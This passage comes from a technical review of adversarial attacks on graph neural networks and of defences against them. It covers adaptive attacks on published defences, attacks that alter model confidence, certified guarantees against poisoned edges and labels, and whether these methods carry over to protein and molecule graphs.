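*Less is More* (2025) combines the two kinds of model in a third way. It trains a GCN and a feature-only network to produce matching representations of each node. On clean Cora, the method was less accurate than competing methods, but it overtook them as Mettack changed more edges, up to 25%. The models were trained on clean graphs, so this experiment tested evasion, not poisoning.

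All of these methods depend on how informative the features are. Ma and colleagues, who tested richer features from language models, also suggest using these models to predict labels where true ones are scarce. A student like UM-GNN's could learn directly from the predicted labels, which false citations couldn't corrupt, although false text could.

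## Do the defences survive an attacker who knows about them?

Most of the defences fail against an attacker who knows about them. In nearly all the tests described so far, the attacker chose false edges to fool an undefended GCN, and researchers then tried the same edges on a defended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account when choosing the edges. In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven well-known defences this way. Estimates of the defences' robustness fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN.

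One of the seven was RGCN, which gives less weight to nodes with high variance. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on UAG or UM-GNN, so the evidence about those two is indirect.

### Seven defences out of 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work, then chose seven that cover most of the categories, preferring highly cited methods with public code. They chose the seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't have picked out the weak ones.

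| Defence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes that share too few features |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler one that keeps only its main patterns |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph while training the GNN |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the data and penalises inconsistent predictions |
| GNNGuard | Down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes and deletes the most dissimilar |
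| RGCN | Represents nodes as distributions and down-weights those with high variance |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with something close to a median |

Mujkanovic and colleagues put UAG in the same category as RGCN, but of the two they attacked only RGCN. They left out the miscellaneous category, which contains UM-GNN and two other methods, because those two have purposes other than defence. That reason doesn't apply to UM-GNN.

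### Finding edges that a defence lets through

Many defences identify false edges by a property that their designers often found by studying a single attack. An attacker can respond by using only false edges that lack this property. For example, the attacker can get past Jaccard-GCN by linking papers on different topics that share some words. Mujkanovic and colleagues developed the first version of this attack in about half an hour.

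Researchers spent three days attacking SVD-GCN. Its simplified matrix removes most of the edges that Nettack adds, but keeps edges between well-connected papers. In the strongest global attacks on SVD-GCN, the changed edges joined papers with about 20 neighbours on average, compared with two in attacks on a GCN. Changing 2% of the edges, or about 100, lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

GNNGuard obstructs gradient-based attacks because it deletes any edge whose two nodes have a similarity below 0.1. A deleted edge has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can't tell how much damage the edge would do if the defence kept it. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that every possible edge had a useful gradient, then tested the resulting edges on the unmodified defence. The successful edges joined papers with very similar words.

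A direct attack without such repairs can fail for purely technical reasons. That might be why Ngo and colleagues found only marginal differences when they ran PR-BCD directly against defended models.

### Meta-PGD

Mettack accounts for training but never takes back a change. PGD can revise its changes but ignores their effect on training. Mujkanovic and colleagues combined the two in Meta-PGD, which updates the fractional changes $S$ as follows:

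$$S\leftarrow\Pi_\Delta\Big(S+\alpha\,\nabla_S\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta_T(S)}(A'(S),X),y\big)\Big)$$

$A'(S)$ is the partly changed graph, $\theta_T(S)$ are the weights after $T$ steps of training on it, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Delta$ shrinks the changes to fit the budget. In each round, the attacker retrains the model on $A'(S)$ and differentiates through that training, as in Mettack, then updates the fractional changes as in PGD. Finally, the attacker draws 100 ordinary graphs and keeps the most damaging one.

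The attacker's choice of loss also matters. The usual training loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so an attacker who maximises it wastes edge changes on papers that the model already misclassifies. Mujkanovic and colleagues used losses that level off for such papers, and at each budget they kept whichever attack did the most damage. Meta-PGD did slightly better than Mettack overall, though not against every defence.

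### What the adaptive attacks did

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues call Cora-ML, although its 2,485 papers and 1,433 word features match the largest connected piece of Cora. Their score for global attacks is the area between a model's accuracy curve and the feature-only line:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{features}}\big)\,db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $b_0$ is the budget at which that accuracy falls to $a_{\text{features}}$, the accuracy of the feature-only model. If two models both start 20 points above $a_{\text{features}}$ and decline steadily, one that reaches it at a budget of 8% scores twice as high as one that reaches it at 4%. The scale runs from 0 for the feature-only model to 1 for perfect accuracy.

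The table gives the scores on Cora-ML. "GCN's edges" means the attacker optimised the changes against the undefended GCN, and "own edges" means the attacker optimised them against the model in that row.

| Model | Poisoning, GCN's edges | Poisoning, own edges | Evasion, GCN's edges | Evasion, own edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (undefended) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
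| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Every defence looks better than the GCN when the attacker designs the attack against the GCN, but in poisoning that advantage almost disappears when he designs it against the defence instead. GNNGuard, which had by far the lowest error rates on citation networks in the 2026 benchmark, drops from the best score to slightly below the GCN's.

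The 40% average is a drop in this kind of score, not in accuracy. The poisoning scores in the table fall by about 44% on average, or 36% without SVD-GCN, so SVD-GCN's collapse isn't the main reason for the drop. Soft-Median-GDC still scored clearly higher than the GCN under evasion attacks, and GRAND did well on Citeseer, so some of the gains were real, though smaller than originally reported.

The GCN in this comparison is stronger than the usual baseline because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned its settings for robustness, as they did for most of the defences. Such settings can matter a lot. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) reported in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* gaps of up to 50% between ways of choosing a network's random starting weights. A defence that beats an untuned GCN may therefore do so because its settings are better.

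The comparison may still overstate the defences' robustness. An attack gives only an upper bound on how robust a model is. Many researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, but only one team worked on attacking each defence, so a later attack could lower a defence's score further.

### RGCN, the uncertainty-based method they tested

RGCN scored slightly higher than the GCN against edges optimised to attack the GCN, with 0.15 versus 0.12 in poisoning and 0.28 versus 0.21 in evasion. Against edges optimised to attack RGCN, it scored 0.11 in poisoning and 0.22 in evasion, about the same as the GCN's scores.

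Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the standard attacks directly on RGCN, because all of its formulas have usable gradients. They changed only one small constant, to keep the calculation stable when they differentiated through training.

The edges that fooled RGCN were also much like those that fooled the GCN. In global attacks, the papers they affected had 1.87 neighbours on average, compared with 1.98 for the GCN. When Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the GCN on graphs poisoned to attack RGCN, it scored 0.11, slightly worse than on graphs poisoned to attack the GCN itself. The variance weights therefore don't seem to have made the attacker choose a different kind of edge, which fits with RGCN giving ordinary variances to papers with ordinary words.

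UAG could do better or worse. Unlike RGCN's initial variances, UAG's uncertainty estimates can respond to a false edge, but this also gives the attacker a way to change them.

### Two ways to defeat uncertainty weights

Take the paper with two true neighbours again, and weight each score by $e^{-U}$, where $U$ is the uncertainty of the node it comes from. The prediction stays right as long as

$$\sum_{\text{true}}e^{-U_j}>\sum_{\text{false}}e^{-U_j}$$

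where the left-hand sum includes the paper itself. The attacker can add false neighbours that look certain, which raises the right-hand side, or make the true neighbours look uncertain, which lowers the left. Suppose a certain node has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a weight of 0.90, and an uncertain one has an uncertainty of 1 and a weight of 0.37:

| False neighbours | True neighbours | False edges needed to flip the prediction |
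|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Certain | 8 |
| Certain | Certain | 4 |
| Certain | Uncertain | 2 |

Without a defence, it takes four edges. The weights double that number in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second, and lower it in the third, which makes the paper easier to attack than if it had no defence. But the attacker must also use edges to disturb the true neighbours, so this approach saves him edges overall only if those neighbours support several of his targets.

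The attacker doesn't have to find such edges by hand. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend including a defence's own loss terms in the attack, and an attacker could include uncertainty in the same way. The exponential and the minimum that UAG uses have usable gradients. Monte Carlo dropout adds randomness, but Mujkanovic and colleagues handled the randomness in GRAND by using the same random seed in every round. An adaptive attack on UAG therefore looks feasible, although it would take a lot of computation because the attacker would have to follow the training of three networks.

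### How easily can an attacker change a model's confidence?

The most direct evidence comes from Dang and colleagues' attacks on confidence. Their attacker knows the model, a GCN, and can add or remove edges only at the target node.

Lowering confidence was easy. In a test on 100 nodes, random edge changes lowered it by an average of 0.237 without changing any labels. Dang and colleagues' attack lowered it by 0.364. If the top class in a three-class prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) loses 0.364 and the other two classes split it equally, the prediction's entropy rises from 0.39 to 1.01, and its weight $e^{-U}$ falls from 0.67 to 0.36. In the earlier UnGSL example, with a threshold of 0.5, that node's influence would drop from slightly above normal to a tenth of normal. Its predicted label would still be correct, so a defender who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice.

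They also tested methods for correcting a GNN's calibration. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on Cora for five of the nine:

| Calibration method | No attack | Attack that raises confidence | Attack that lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Vector scaling | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.091 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| CaGCN | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.108 |
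| DCGC | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.028 |

CaGCN spreads confidence between connected nodes. It had the lowest error of the five on the clean graph and the highest when the attacker lowered confidence. DCGC changes the edge weights to favour informative edges, and under the same attack it had the lowest error of any method on all eight graphs in the study.

DCGC's result is encouraging for defences that reweight edges, but GNNGuard also looked strong until someone adapted the attack to it. DCGC's calibration error on Cora even fell under attack. This can happen if the model was already overconfident, because an attack that lowers its confidence then improves its calibration.

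Dang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks. For the attack that lowers confidence, this follows from the definition of ECE. If the attacker could lower the confidence of every prediction to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the ECE would be the accuracy minus $1/K$, or 0.66 for a model that is 80% accurate on seven classes. The claim doesn't hold for the attack that raises confidence under the standard definition of ECE. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of one minus its accuracy, which is 0.20 in this example and shrinks as accuracy rises.

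All these experiments changed the graph after training. They show that changing edges can greatly alter a model's confidence, but not that an attacker could do the same through poisoning and so defeat a defence. The closest evidence on poisoning comes from image classifiers. Dang and colleagues cite a study in which corrupted training data made models' predictions much less uncertain while the models stayed accurate on ordinary images. A GNN affected in the same way would make confident predictions, which an uncertainty-based defence would not down-weight.

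### Does the attacker need to know the defence?

Ngo and colleagues argue that real attackers don't know which defence they face. Mujkanovic and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, its parameters and all the data, but they agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know this much. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite edges freely, which a real adversary may not be able to do. The survey makes an exception for fraud and security, where opponents actively adapt.

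The reply is weaker for poisoning than for evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tried each model's poisoned graphs on all the others, and the edges they had optimised against ProGNN worked well almost everywhere:

| Defence | GCN's edges | ProGNN's edges | Own edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
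| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

An attacker who doesn't know about GNNGuard can therefore remove most of its advantage by preparing for a different defence. Keeping the choice of defence secret helps more against evasion attacks, where GNNGuard scored 0.38 when the edges were chosen to attack ProGNN, compared with 0.15 when they were chosen to attack GNNGuard itself.

These attackers still had the whole graph and the labels. In Zügner and Günnemann's earlier test, an attacker who could see only part of the graph did much less damage. Limiting attackers' access to the data may therefore protect a model more than keeping the defence secret.

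The reply is much stronger when the false edges are accidental. Errors from a faulty experiment aren't chosen to get past a filter, so a defence that fails against an adaptive attack could still help with ordinary errors. But researchers would have to test it on realistic errors to find out, because Nettack's edges don't represent those either.

### Have newer defences faced adaptive attacks?

Grimm, a 2025 defence by Liu, Li and colleagues, monitors a GNN during training. It records how each node's vector and the messages along each edge change from one round of training to the next, and these records are called trajectories. Grimm generates many possible trajectories, discards those that resemble trajectories from a trusted part of the graph, and uses the rest as detectors. When the trajectory of a node or edge matches a detector, Grimm deletes or restores the suspicious edge and returns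 the model's weights to an earlier state.

Under a Mettack attack with a 20% budget on Cora, Grimm raised a GCN's accuracy from 59.0% to 73.5%, about the same as Jaccard-GCN's 73.2%. Grimm also raised the accuracy of GraphSAGE, a GNN designed to handle new nodes, from 63.9% to 79.5%. On Pubmed, the best version with Grimm reached 79.3%, below ProGNN's 82.6%.

Grimm has an advantage in these tests because Liu and colleagues gave it a tenth of each graph, guaranteed free of false edges. A defender with only one suspect graph has no such guarantee. When the trusted trajectories came from outside the attacked graph, accuracy on Cora fell from 73.8% to 65.7% for a graph attention network and from 73.5% to 71.0% for a GCN.

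Liu and colleagues also give a theorem that some function can always separate the trajectories of attacked nodes from those of other nodes. But this is true of any two groups with no trajectories in common, so the theorem doesn't establish that Grimm's detectors will find the difference. An attacker could also try to make the difference smaller by adding a penalty for unusual trajectories to Mettack's loss, since Mettack already follows the model through every step of training. The paper tests Grimm against Mettack and two other existing attacks, but none designed to evade Grimm.

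Most other recent defences have faced similar tests:

| Defence | Year | Attacks in the reported tests |
|---|---|---|
| UnGSL | 2025 | Random edges |
| β-GNN | 2025 | Mettack and Nettack |
| Entropy Defense | 2025 | Nettack |
| Grimm | 2025 | Mettack, CLGA and RL-S2V |
| Contrastive adversarial training | 2026 | Three existing attacks on labels |
| GPromptShield | 2026 | Existing attacks and a set of ready-made adaptive graphs |
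| RGDM | 2026 | Mettack and attacks designed around RGDM |

Only one of the seven defences was tested against attacks designed to defeat it, and one more was tested against adaptive attacks designed to defeat other defences. Seven papers are too few to estimate how common adaptive testing is across the field, but it hasn't become routine since 2022.

*GPromptShield* (2026) uses the poisoned and evasion graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published, about 2,700 in total. These make a quick first test, because a defence that fails on any of them isn't robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would pass part of the test if the set left out the graphs made for it, even though an attack designed against it defeats it.

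*RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that generates additional graph structures and uses them in training. In one test, the attacker knows about the defence and changes the final, enlarged graph. In another, he differentiates through the step that selects edges. In both tests, RGDM still improved the accuracy of the GNN it was protecting. The first test lets the attacker change a graph he normally wouldn't see, but it doesn't test whether he could mislead the generator by changing the original graph.

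Developers' own adaptive tests have overestimated robustness before. Mujkanovic and colleagues found stronger attacks on both SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC than the developers had used in their tests. The RGDM paper therefore limits its claim to the attacks it tested at one fixed budget.

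## What can be proved about a model trained on a poisoned graph?

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction can't change while the attacker stays within a stated budget. The certificate covers every set of false edges within that budget, including those an attacker would choose with full knowledge of the defence, whereas a failed attack shows only that one set did no harm. A certificate gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, while an attack gives only an upper bound.

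Researchers can now prove useful guarantees about GNNs trained on flipped labels, but the guarantees for false edges so far add little to what a feature-only model already provides.

Papers usually report certified accuracy at a given budget of changes. This is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably stay the same under that many changes.

### Splitting the data and counting votes

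The most common certificate comes from a method that Levine and Feizi introduced for images in 2021. Gosch and colleagues extended it to graphs in their 2026 paper on certification. To protect against false edges, it works as follows:

1. Assign every edge to one of $k$ parts with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number. Here the input is the features of the two nodes the edge connects.
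2. Train a separate GNN on each part, with fixed random seeds. Every GNN gets all the nodes, features and labels, but only its own part's edges.
3. Classify each node with all $k$ models and take the majority vote.

A false edge lands in one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If $n_1$ models vote for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction survives

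$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it wouldn't. With 60 votes against 30, fifteen changes produce a tie at 45. The prediction therefore tolerates 15 changes if ties favour the winner, and 14 if they favour the runner-up.

The hash matters because an edge's part must not depend on the other edges. If the defender sorted the edges and assigned them to parts in turn, one false edge near the top of the list could move all the later ones to different parts and change every model.

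The defender can use this proof even if his graph is poisoned. Suppose he counts the votes on that graph and finds that a prediction tolerates 15 changes. If the graph has at most 15 false or missing edges, the true graph is within 15 changes of it and would give the same prediction. But the proof guarantees only that the two predictions match, and both could still be wrong.

With $k$ parts, even a unanimous vote tolerates at most $k/2$ changes, so a strong guarantee needs many parts. This is practical for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training. With 1,000 parts, each model still trains on 50 images, and the certified accuracy is 50% against 392 flipped labels.

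### Why graphs are hard to split

Gosch and colleagues found that the method performs poorly on citation networks, which have too few labels and edges to divide. They trained on 30% of Cora-ML's papers, or 843 labels. Splitting these into 80 parts leaves each model about ten labels for seven topics. The vote's accuracy on clean data was then about 40%, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on everything. With 100 parts, it was just over 20%.

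Edges also become scarce as the number of parts grows. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 50 parts leaves about 160 in each, so the average paper has 0.1 neighbours. A GCN with almost no edges is nearly a feature-only model. With more than about 30 parts, the vote was less accurate than a feature-only model.

### ST-GPA: filling in the missing labels and edges

The solution that Gosch and colleagues propose, ST-GPA, adds invented labels or edges to each part before training the final model on it. For labels, it first spreads the part's few real labels along the citations:

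$$S^{\text{new}}=0.9\,\tilde A S+0.1\,Y$$

$Y$ records the part's real labels, $S$ holds every paper's score for each topic, and $\tilde A$ is a matrix of averaging weights similar to a GCN's. ST-GPA repeats this step until the scores settle, then gives guessed labels to the 50 highest-scoring papers in each topic. It then trains a GNN on the enlarged set and adds that model's 50 most confident predictions per topic. Spreading labels first works better because ten labels are too few to train a GNN well.

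The proof still holds because each part's predictions depend only on its own labels and on data that the attacker can't change in this setting. One flipped label may produce hundreds of wrong predictions, but all of them will be in the same part.

To add edges, ST-GPA trains a GNN on the sparse part and uses it to predict every paper's topic. It then links the pairs of papers predicted with the most confidence to share a topic, and trains a second GNN on the denser graph.

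These additions restored most of the lost accuracy. Clean accuracy rose to around 80% in the label version, 76% in the edge version and 67% in a joint version that certifies against both kinds of change. With 80 parts, the label version can tolerate at most 40 label flips, or about 5% of Cora-ML's training labels. With 800 parts, the edge version can tolerate at most 400 changed edges, or about 5% of the edges. The joint version needs a large graph such as Pubmed. On smaller graphs it could use only about ten parts and certified almost no predictions against even one change.

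The edge guarantee is less impressive than it looks. When Cora-ML is split into 800 parts, each part has only about ten real edges, whereas ST-GPA may add up to 20 times as many edges as the whole original graph had. Each model therefore learns from a graph that ST-GPA has built almost entirely from features and labels, so citations have little effect on it, whether true or false. A fairer baseline than the paper's plain feature-only model would be the same procedure started with no citations. It would be immune to false edges and might be about as accurate.

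The graph also added little accuracy to protect. In Gosch and colleagues' set-up, a feature-only model scored 74.0% on Cora-ML, less than five points below the GCN. On Citeseer it scored 70.4%, above the GCN's 67.5% with no attack on the graph.

On one older graphics card, training the label version took 6.4 seconds per part on Cora-ML, or less than nine minutes for 80 parts. The edge version took 9.3 seconds per part on Pubmed when it added as many edges as the graph already had, so 800 parts would take about two hours. The label version also ran on OGB-arXiv, but the edge version was too computationally demanding there. Both versions rely on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, they began to help when 60% of edges did so and worked well when more than 70% did.

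### PGNNCert: more kinds of change

If a graph is split by edges, an attacker who injects a fake paper with 100 links can affect up to 100 parts. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PGNNCert, which has a second way of splitting that avoids this. It treats each edge as two one-way messages and puts all of a node's outgoing messages in the same part, so a fake node affects only one model, however many links it has. But an ordinary false edge carries messages in both directions, so it can affect two models. If the vote is 60 to 30, the prediction tolerates 15 fake nodes but only seven changed edges.

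Li and colleagues describe this as a defence against arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and features. It doesn't cover labels, and the claim about features is too broad for node classification, because every part contains all the labelled papers and rewriting one of them can change every model. Gosch and colleagues make a similar objection. The proof does work for unlabelled papers other than the target, because their words reach the models only through messages.

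A feature-only model withstands any number of the remaining changes, because it uses no edges and never trains on unlabelled papers, fake or real. PGNNCert's guarantee is therefore useful only where its certified accuracy is higher than the feature-only model's. On Cora-ML, PGNNCert with 60 parts had a clean accuracy of 67.5% and a certified accuracy of 58.8% at a budget of 25. When Gosch and colleagues reran the method on the citation networks, it scored below a feature-only model on all of them.

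PGNNCert can also certify models that classify whole graphs. Li and colleagues tested this on two collections of protein graphs, each with two classes. They compared it with Bagging, an older method that trains its models on random samples of the data. These are the certified accuracies by number of changed edges:

| Collection and method | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS, Bagging | 75.6% | 20.5% | 0% | 0% |
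| PROTEINS, PGNNCert split by edges | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| DD, Bagging | 78.5% | 31.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DD, PGNNCert split by edges | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |

PGNNCert is clearly better than Bagging. But with two classes, once ten edges have been changed, it guarantees lower accuracy than always predicting the larger class. That baseline is right at least about half the time, and false edges don't affect it.

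### Exact certificates for flipped labels

Counting votes underestimates robustness because it assumes that one change is always enough to flip a model's vote. An exact certificate finds the true limit by working out how training would respond to every possible set of changes. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) does this for flipped labels with a method called LabelCert.

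They used the fact that a neural network becomes mathematically simpler as its layers get wider. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, an infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss classifies node $t$ by the sign of

$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$, and $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the prediction for node $t$. This measure, the neural tangent kernel, depends on the network's design, the features and the edges, but not on the labels. Training sets only the weights $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a constant $C$.

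Flipping a label changes both $y_i$ and the weights, so the attacker's problem still contains a training problem. But a known set of equations holds exactly when the weights are optimal. LabelCert adds these equations as constraints, rewrites the whole problem in a form that standard optimisation software can handle, and finds the worst possible labels. The prediction is safe if $p_t$ keeps its sign with those labels.

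Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on the two largest topics in Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers from each. Their results show that true citations help against false labels. After one flipped label, certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP (a GNN that averages over larger neighbourhoods), 52.8% for GraphSAGE, and only 22.7% for a model that used features alone.

These figures treat each test paper separately, as if the attacker could flip different labels for each one. In reality the attacker poisons the data only once, so Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, which finds the one set of flips that changes the most predictions. With a fifth of the labels flipped, none of the GNNs they compared had a certifiably safe prediction for any paper considered separately, but no single set of flips could change more than 60% of a GNN's test predictions.

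As more labels were flipped, the share of safe predictions fell quickly, then levelled off. For a GCN it was 86.4% with one flipped label, 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three, and it barely changed between four and five. Sabanayagam and colleagues don't know why. One possible explanation is that a few flips can make the model assign every paper to the same topic, which changes only the predictions that were for the other topic. To change the rest as well, an attacker would have to make the model swap the two topics, which should take many more flips.

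LabelCert's main limitation is that the computation it needs can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Gosch and colleagues put its limit at 100 to 200 training labels. The guarantee is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, the probability that it holds increases with width.

They also compared ST-GPA with LabelCert on the two-topic version of Cora-ML:

| Certified accuracy | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
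|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 36.2% ± 1.4 |
| LabelCert | 68.7% ± 6.8 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

ST-GPA's lead at 10% is consistent with the claim that LabelCert is exact, because the two methods certify different models. A conservative estimate for a robust model can be higher than the exact figure for a less robust one.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made exact certification much faster. If $C$ is small enough, every $\alpha_i$ equals $C$ whatever the labels are, so the prediction is a weighted vote of the labels. The attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels that contribute most. Suppose five labels contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 9. Flipping the first lowers the total to 3, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −3, so the prediction tolerates one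 flip. Forcing $C$ to be small can reduce accuracy.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used exact certificates to improve the vote count. With ten parts, counting votes alone cannot certify more than five flips, but a model trained on 5,000 images rarely changes its vote because of one false label. By calculating how many flips each model tolerates, they certified a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10 with ten parts, more than the 173 they could certify with 1,000 parts. This method might suit graphs, where using many parts causes so much trouble, but they tested it only on images.

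### What each claim covers

All four papers claim to be the first to do something, and the claims are compatible because they concern different attackers and models. For node classification, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | What the attacker may change | What must stay clean | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGNNCert | Edges, unlabelled nodes and their features | Labels, labelled nodes and the target's features | A vote of any GNNs |
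| ST-GPA | Labels, edges or both | All features | A vote of any GNNs |
| LabelCert | Labels | All features and edges | One very wide GNN |

Li and colleagues were the first to certify against a mixture of changes to edges, nodes and features. ST-GPA is presented as the first *effective* certificate against both edge and label poisoning, where "effective" means better than a feature-only model. LabelCert is the first exact certificate against poisoning derived for a neural network, and the faster version by Mohgaonkar and colleagues is the first to work on ordinary image datasets.

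### What a proof adds to uncertainty weighting

Unlike uncertainty weights, the vote count works even if the defender can't recognise any false edges. It also gives him a number to compare with his estimate of how many errors the data contains. If he suspects 100 false edges, for example, he can see that a guarantee against 15 doesn't help him.

The two approaches can be combined. ST-GPA already uses each model's confidence to choose which labels and edges to add. If that confidence is misplaced, the vote becomes less accurate, but the proof still holds. A defender could also train UAG or UM-GNN on each part instead of a plain GCN, as long as they fixed the random seeds for Monte Carlo dropout. But each part has so few edges that these models would have little evidence about which edges to trust.

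### Prediction sets that survive poisoning

A certificate can also protect the uncertainty estimate. Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An unclear example gets a larger set. The defender sets the threshold for including a class from the model's scores on calibration data, which are labelled examples kept out of training. This works if the calibration and test examples come from the same source, but an attacker who poisons the training or calibration data can make the sets too large or too small.

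In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) applied partition-and-vote to both training and calibration. They split the training data, trained a classifier on each part, and scored each class by its share of the votes. They also split the calibration data, produced one prediction set from each part, and kept the classes that appeared in enough of the sets.

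One experiment on CIFAR-10 split only the calibration data, into 22 parts. For 90% coverage, a class must appear in at least 18 of the 22 resulting prediction sets to enter the final set. A class in all 22 stays in the final set after four calibration images are poisoned, because each image can remove it from only one of the 22. A class in two sets stays out even after 15 are poisoned. With four poisoned images, 93% of the final sets were guaranteed not to lose a class.

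Poisoned training data was much harder to guard against. With 100 training parts, only 34% of the sets had the same guarantee against four poisoned training images. The sets also contained 3.2 of the ten classes on average, up from 0.9 in the calibration experiment.

Nobody seems to have tried this on a graph. It looks feasible for false edges, because the bounds for training data require only that each change affects one classifier's votes, and ST-GPA's way of splitting edges ensures that. Protection against false calibration labels would be harder, because at 90% coverage each calibration part needs at least nine labelled examples. That makes 198 for 22 parts, while the usual Cora set-up has only 140 labels for training.

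## Do these defences carry over to proteins, molecules and brain wiring?

The defences carry over only in part, because they rely on four properties of citation networks: nodes have informative features, connected nodes usually share a label, all the data forms one large graph, and most nodes have few edges. Protein networks, molecule collections and brain graphs each lack at least two of these properties.

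| Property | Cora | Protein networks | Molecule collections | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative node features | Words | Sometimes none | Atom types | Often computed from the edges |
| Connected nodes share labels | Usually | Depends on the label | Atoms have no labels | Regions have no labels |
| One large graph | Yes | Yes | No, thousands of small ones | No, one or more per person |
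| Edges per node | About 4 | Often tens or hundreds | Rarely more than 4 | About 12 in the case study below |

A map of every neuron in a single brain is one large graph, so it is more like a protein network than a set of brain scans.

### Protein networks: features made of edges

A standard test network, ogbn-proteins, links 132,534 proteins from eight species through about 39.6 million edges, which represent associations between proteins. The task is to predict which of 112 functions each protein has. The proteins have no features of their own (*Open Graph Benchmark*, 2020). Each edge has eight confidence scores, one per type of evidence. The benchmark's baseline models average each score across a protein's edges and use the eight averages as the protein's features.

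UM-GNN's student model is safe from false edges only because it uses node features alone. Here every false edge changes those features, which removes UM-GNN's main protection. For example, if a protein has three edges with an average score of 0.3, adding one false edge with a score of 0.9 raises the average to 0.45.

It also leaves the defender without a fallback model that false edges can't affect. Stanković and Lisica (2025), in *Edge-aware baselines for ogbn-proteins in PyTorch Geometric*, added up the edge scores instead of averaging them. Their best model without message passing had an AUC of 0.743, against 0.792 for GraphSAGE. The gap is much smaller in the leaderboard results that *GIPA* (2021) cites, with 0.720 for a model without message passing and 0.725 for a GCN. But false edges can lower all four AUCs, including those of the models without message passing.

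The scores are hard to interpret anyway. Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-label Node Classification On Graph-Structured Data*, found that 89% of the test proteins have no recorded function, and warned that this inflates AUC. Suppose 10% of the proteins with any recorded function have a particular one. A model that could only identify which proteins have any recorded function would then have an AUC of about 0.95 for that particular function. The sum of a protein's edge scores may help a model do this, because well-studied proteins tend to have both more edges and more recorded functions.

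A defender could restore the student's protection by giving the student information that doesn't come from the interaction records, such as each protein's amino-acid sequence. UM-GNN would also need a separate entropy and weight for each protein function, because its entropy formula assumes that a node has exactly one label and a protein can have dozens of functions.

### Protein networks: neighbours that differ

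Zhao and colleagues measured homophily in graphs whose nodes have several labels by dividing the number of labels two connected nodes share by the number of distinct labels they have between them. Two connected proteins with functions {A, B, C} and {C, D} score 1/4. The average over all edges was 0.15 for ogbn-proteins, compared with 0.76 for DBLP, a network of researchers who write papers together. The many proteins without recorded functions probably lower the ogbn-proteins average. Homophily also depends on what the labels describe. Two networks that label proteins by where in the cell they work had higher homophily than most of the graphs Zhao and colleagues measured.

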